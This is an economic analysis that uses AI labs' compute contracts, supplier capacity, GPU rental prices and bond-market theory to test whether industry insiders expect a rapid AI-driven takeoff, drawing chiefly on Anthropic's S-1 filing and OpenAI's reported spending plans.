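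AI labs are the buyers best informed about a possible takeoff, because they test models before release and can measure the share of their research that AI does. Hyperscalers know what thousands of customers use and pay for. Suppliers such as TSMC and SK hynix know mainly what their customers order, although TSMC also interviews the cloud companies. A supplier's confidence is therefore mostly secondhand evidence of what labs and hyperscalers believe.

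Hyperscalers depend on the labs more than they appear to. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum commitment made up 19% of it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). OpenAI's agreement with Amazon is worth about $138 billion. If the backlog included all of that, the two labs accounted for 43% of it.

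### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs in order to sell shares to the public, on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Its largest contracts with computing suppliers vary a lot in how firmly they bind the company:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
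| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 – July 2033 | It pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 – April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 – June 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 – 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

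The SpaceX figure, from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, overstates the firm commitment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and calculated that Anthropic could exit both agreements by the end of May 2027. The cost from October 2026 until then would be no more than about $25 billion.

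Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion in the November 10 amendment. The company expects to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the 2030 figure includes the first year, payments grow by about 25% a year until then. Payments after 2030 average only $30 billion a year, because most computing contracts end in the early 2030s while some leases run much longer.

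*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments listed a week earlier were conditional or terminable. Some depend on a supplier raising money or securing a building. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure its lease. Nearly all the conditional payments fall after September 2027, so the commitments for the first year are much firmer than those for later years.

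Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of its future services as of June 2026, and many can reduce their use or leave at little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic itself has committed to paying more than 80 times that amount, so its orders reflect its own forecast of demand rather than contracted sales.

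### OpenAI's plans and its contracts

OpenAI's published figures are mostly plans. In July, Hess reported that the company had raised its projected computing spending through 2030 by 25% (*OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, 2026). Stan found a still higher figure in an investor presentation from that month (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

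Analysts at Bernstein estimated that OpenAI's disclosed contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030 if every project went ahead on schedule, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). That is 82% of the $750 billion plan and 72% of the $856 billion one, if they cover the same years. The largest agreements are with Oracle (about $300 billion) and Microsoft (about $250 billion). These and the Amazon agreement usually run for five to eight years. OpenAI's contract with the neocloud CoreWeave has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum.

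OpenAI was still signing contracts for compute in November. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of AMD hardware, about a tenth of the capacity planned at the Ohio site where Nvidia guarantees its leases.

### What suppliers' caution shows

Suppliers expect large growth, but they have expanded capacity cautiously. Memory makers are constructing buildings before they buy equipment, and GE Vernova waited until 2026 to speed up its expansion. An analyst might conclude that suppliers doubt their customers' stated demand.

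In the newsvendor model, a severe shortage can occur even when the supplier and buyers share the same forecast, which suggests a milder interpretation. Suppose a supplier has the same forecast as the buyers above, with a median of 100, but an idle unit of capacity costs it 1.5 times as much as a missing one. It should build 88 units, enough to cover demand in 40% of cases. Buyers that order 140 will then receive 63% of their order, and buyers that order 215 will receive 41%.

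A supplier's caution is informative when its forecast is much lower than its customers'. In January, TSMC forecast 50-something percent annual growth in accelerator revenue, which is fast for a manufacturer but well below what Amodei expected of the industry a month later.

### Three explanations for the orders

Labs and hyperscalers may be ordering so much because their paying customers use more AI every month, because they fear losing to rivals, or because they expect an AI takeoff. These motives overlap, but they lead to somewhat different behavior:

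| | Growth in paid use | Fear of rivals | Expected takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract length | About the useful life of the hardware | Long enough to keep capacity from rivals | Centered on the years of the takeoff |
| Prepayment | Only for a discount | To get ahead in the queue | Large, if cash is available |
| Premium for early delivery | Up to the profit on lost sales | Higher when a rival expands | High, and lasting for years |
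| Growth beyond revenue | Small | Enough to match rivals | Large, mostly for research |

Contract length is weak evidence of what the labs expect. Most of their big agreements last five to ten years, which is consistent with expecting paid use. But lenders prefer long-term tenants, which may lead a lab to sign for longer than it would like. A short contract can also reflect the seller's wishes. Elon Musk wrote that the short term of the SpaceX agreement "was our request, not Anthropic's".

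The evidence on **prepayment** weakly suggests that insiders don't expect a takeoff. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay well over a year's commitments in advance. Instead, some of its suppliers are lending to it. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, at 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But a company that expected to be far richer in a few years might also choose to pay later.

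The investors' terms are more revealing. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, evidently because it wants proof of paid use before investing that money. Amazon's funding depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes.

Buyers paid **large premiums for early delivery** in 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, about half its computing bill, and told investors that this capacity cost "significantly more" than multi-year capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nvidia said in November that customers were renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips at twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written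 brief.

Revenue from customers can explain premiums of this size. That quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, including computing for research. If extra capacity brought in revenue at the same rate, Anthropic could pay 72% more for it and still cover the cost. It also intends to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, so it doesn't expect to keep paying the premium for years.

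GPU rents were also no longer rising everywhere. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows B200 rents rising to $9.52 an hour and B300 rents falling to $10.85 in the week to November 28. Buyers who expected a takeoff soon should have been eager to take any spare servers, but a few weeks of prices are weak evidence.

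**Growth beyond revenue** is the best of the four tests, because a takeoff is the only one of the three explanations that gives a lab reason to let its computing run far ahead of its sales. Anthropic's computing costs did grow by 77% in the third quarter while its revenue grew by 47%. But its commitments for the following year are modest compared with its recent growth. If computing keeps costing 58 cents per dollar of revenue, $70.7 billion of payments requires

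$70.7 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $122 billion of revenue

over those four quarters. Revenue would have to grow by about 25% a quarter, roughly half its latest rate. Cape Fear Advisors' projections for the same period run from $82 billion if growth keeps slowing to $194 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The payments would take 87% of revenue in the low case and 37% in the high one. Anthropic has bought an amount that needs continued fast growth, and no takeoff.

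OpenAI's figures suggest the same. Between February and July, it raised its planned spending on computing from $600 billion to $856 billion, yet its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion. If the forecasts cover the same years, OpenAI must have raised its revenue forecast, or cut other costs, by more than the extra $256 billion.

Competition matters too. Hess reports that OpenAI, seeking an edge for its models, increased its plan while companies were fighting over computing capacity, and Amodei described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of "the biggest players in the game". Still, labs that face the same growth in demand would expand at the same time even if they ignored one another.

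The best evidence for a takeoff is what Anthropic told investors. On November 2, it said it might "imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and notes its warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. On this reading, a lab might order computing for a takeoff because it fears its competitors, so it would be hard to tell whether the order reflects that fear or an expectation of a takeoff.

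### A Bayesian update

Bayes' rule makes it clear how much depends on assumptions. Multiply the prior probability of each explanation by how likely the observed facts would be if it were true, then scale the results to add up to 100%. The example below concerns the main reason for Anthropic's orders, and the probabilities are judgments:

| | Paid use | Fear of rivals | Takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
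| Prior probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of commitments as moderate as these | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of buying half its computing at short notice | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Product | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Updated probability | 56% | 33% | 11% |

The orders cut the probability of the takeoff explanation from 20% to 11%. This assumes that a lab expecting a takeoff would probably have committed to more, but a lab that fears bankruptcy would not, as the newsvendor example showed. If the chance of moderate commitments under the takeoff explanation is 50% instead of 20%, the updated probability is 24%, slightly higher than before the evidence.

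The two facts also aren't independent, because a lab that signs too few long-term contracts has to buy more at short notice. Counting them as separate evidence exaggerates how much we can learn from the orders.

Anthropic's statement about accelerated progress changes the result more. Suppose the chance of such a statement is 20% if the main reason for the orders is paid use, 30% if it is fear of rivals, and 80% if it is an expected takeoff. The probability of the takeoff explanation then rises from 11% to 30%. The statement is more credible than an interview because a company can be liable for misleading investors, but a lab about to sell shares may also benefit from sounding close to a breakthrough.

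### What bond markets add

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2024), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, proposed looking for the same belief in the much larger bond market. People have less reason to save if they expect to become far richer or die soon, so either expectation should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates. They argued that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon.

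In the simplest version of the theory,

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain of 20% growth, it would be 21%.

Uncertainty weakens the signal. If investors see a 20% chance that consumption will grow by 20% a year for the next decade, and otherwise expect 2%, the ten-year interest rate rises only from 3% to 4.8%. Extra money would be worth little to investors in the rich future, so they value the bond mainly for what it would be worth to them if consumption grows by only 2% a year. A 20% chance that everyone dies within ten years would add 2.2 percentage points. Government deficits or central banks could cause changes of that size.

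The AI build-out can also raise interest rates directly. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses market prices as evidence against an early takeoff, but notes that demand for money might grow as the world invests in chips and electricity. Building the labs' data centers requires borrowing hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not AI ever automates research, so higher rates in 2026 or 2027 would be poor evidence of a takeoff.

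Bonds and hardware orders also reflect different people's beliefs. Bond prices depend on millions of savers, few of whom have seen an unreleased model. Hardware orders come from a few companies that have seen one, but the orders extend only to about 2031 and don't reveal fears of extinction, since expecting extinction gives a buyer no reason to order more chips. If insiders expected a takeoff and bond investors didn't, the labs should want to borrow heavily at rates they considered too low. Anthropic has instead raised most of its money by selling shares, which gives away part of any future gain. This may be because it doesn't expect a takeoff, but its fear of bankruptcy could also explain the choice.

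### Order books against compute forecasts

Amodei gave Patel a forecast for the whole industry, worked out in his head. He thought companies would build 10 to 15 GW of AI computing in 2026 and roughly triple that every year. The comparison below uses the earlier estimates of Nvidia's sales in 2026 and of all AI hardware in 2027, then extends them at 57% a year, in line with TSMC's forecast for accelerator revenue:

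| Year | Amodei's forecast | Estimate from orders and suppliers' forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | About 16 GW from Nvidia alone |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | About 30 GW |
| 2028 | About 100 GW | About 47 GW |
| 2029 | About 300 GW | About 74 GW |

The order books support the first two years of Amodei's forecast but not the last two, and even for 2027, 30 GW is a generous estimate. The figure for 2029 is a quarter of his, and it is probably too high, because revenue has been growing faster than gigawatts. Unofficial estimates have CoWoS capacity only doubling between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. At 24 GW a year, GE Vernova would need more than 12 years to make 300 GW of gas turbines. TSMC has said since January that its outlook has improved, but it would have to be wrong by a very large margin for Amodei to be right about 2029.

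The gap could mean that suppliers don't share his expectations, or that labs have not yet ordered what they will want in 2029. Many chips for that year don't have to be ordered until 2027 or 2028. Turbines and new fabs have to be ordered earlier, so their absence from the order books is stronger evidence than the absence of chip orders.

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that developers could keep expanding their largest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030, with power and chip supply among the tightest limits. Total hardware orders could grow much more slowly without contradicting this estimate, because it describes what is feasible for a single model and part of the growth would come from better chips and longer training.

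### Why a change of belief may not appear in orders

If the heads of every AI lab became convinced tomorrow that a takeoff would start in 2028, they could not get many more chips by then, because fabs, memory plants and turbine factories take two to four years to expand. Deliveries in 2027 would hardly change, and most new orders would join queues that are already full.

A change in insiders' beliefs would appear first in rents for existing capacity. If supply is fixed and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, a 26% increase in demand is enough to raise rents by 60%, the reported increase for the B300. A large jump in rents could therefore come from either a moderate change in beliefs or a good quarter for AI sales.

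Rents for different contract lengths would help to separate a current shortage from an expected takeoff. If a chip costs $10 an hour on a one-year contract and $9 on a two-year contract, the implied rent for the second year is $8 (2 × $9 − $10), so buyers expect the shortage to ease. If they expected a takeoff in the second year, they would push that figure above $10. Analysts could try this with EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026), which describes prices for immediate, one-year and two-year rental, but they would have to allow for the falling value of an aging chip.

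Bids for early places in a queue would be another sign that buyers expect a takeoff soon. A lab that expected a takeoff in 2028 would pay a turbine customer to give up a 2027 delivery slot, but would have little use for a slot in 2031. Many orders for delivery in 2031 are therefore weak evidence that buyers expect a takeoff before 2030. Such orders fit better with a belief that demand for AI will grow for many years.

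A takeoff driven by better software might barely appear in hardware orders. If AI researchers found methods that got the same result with a third of the computing, labs would gain as much as if they had tripled their chips. They might order more hardware later to exploit the new methods, but the acceleration would have begun without it.

Labs can also move computing from customers to research. A lab that splits its chips equally between the two could raise the research share to 80% and have 60% more computing for research the same day. Amodei told Patel that labs face diminishing returns from such a shift, but a lab that expected a takeoff would expect those returns to rise soon. Its orders would stay the same, and outsiders would see only slower service or weaker sales.
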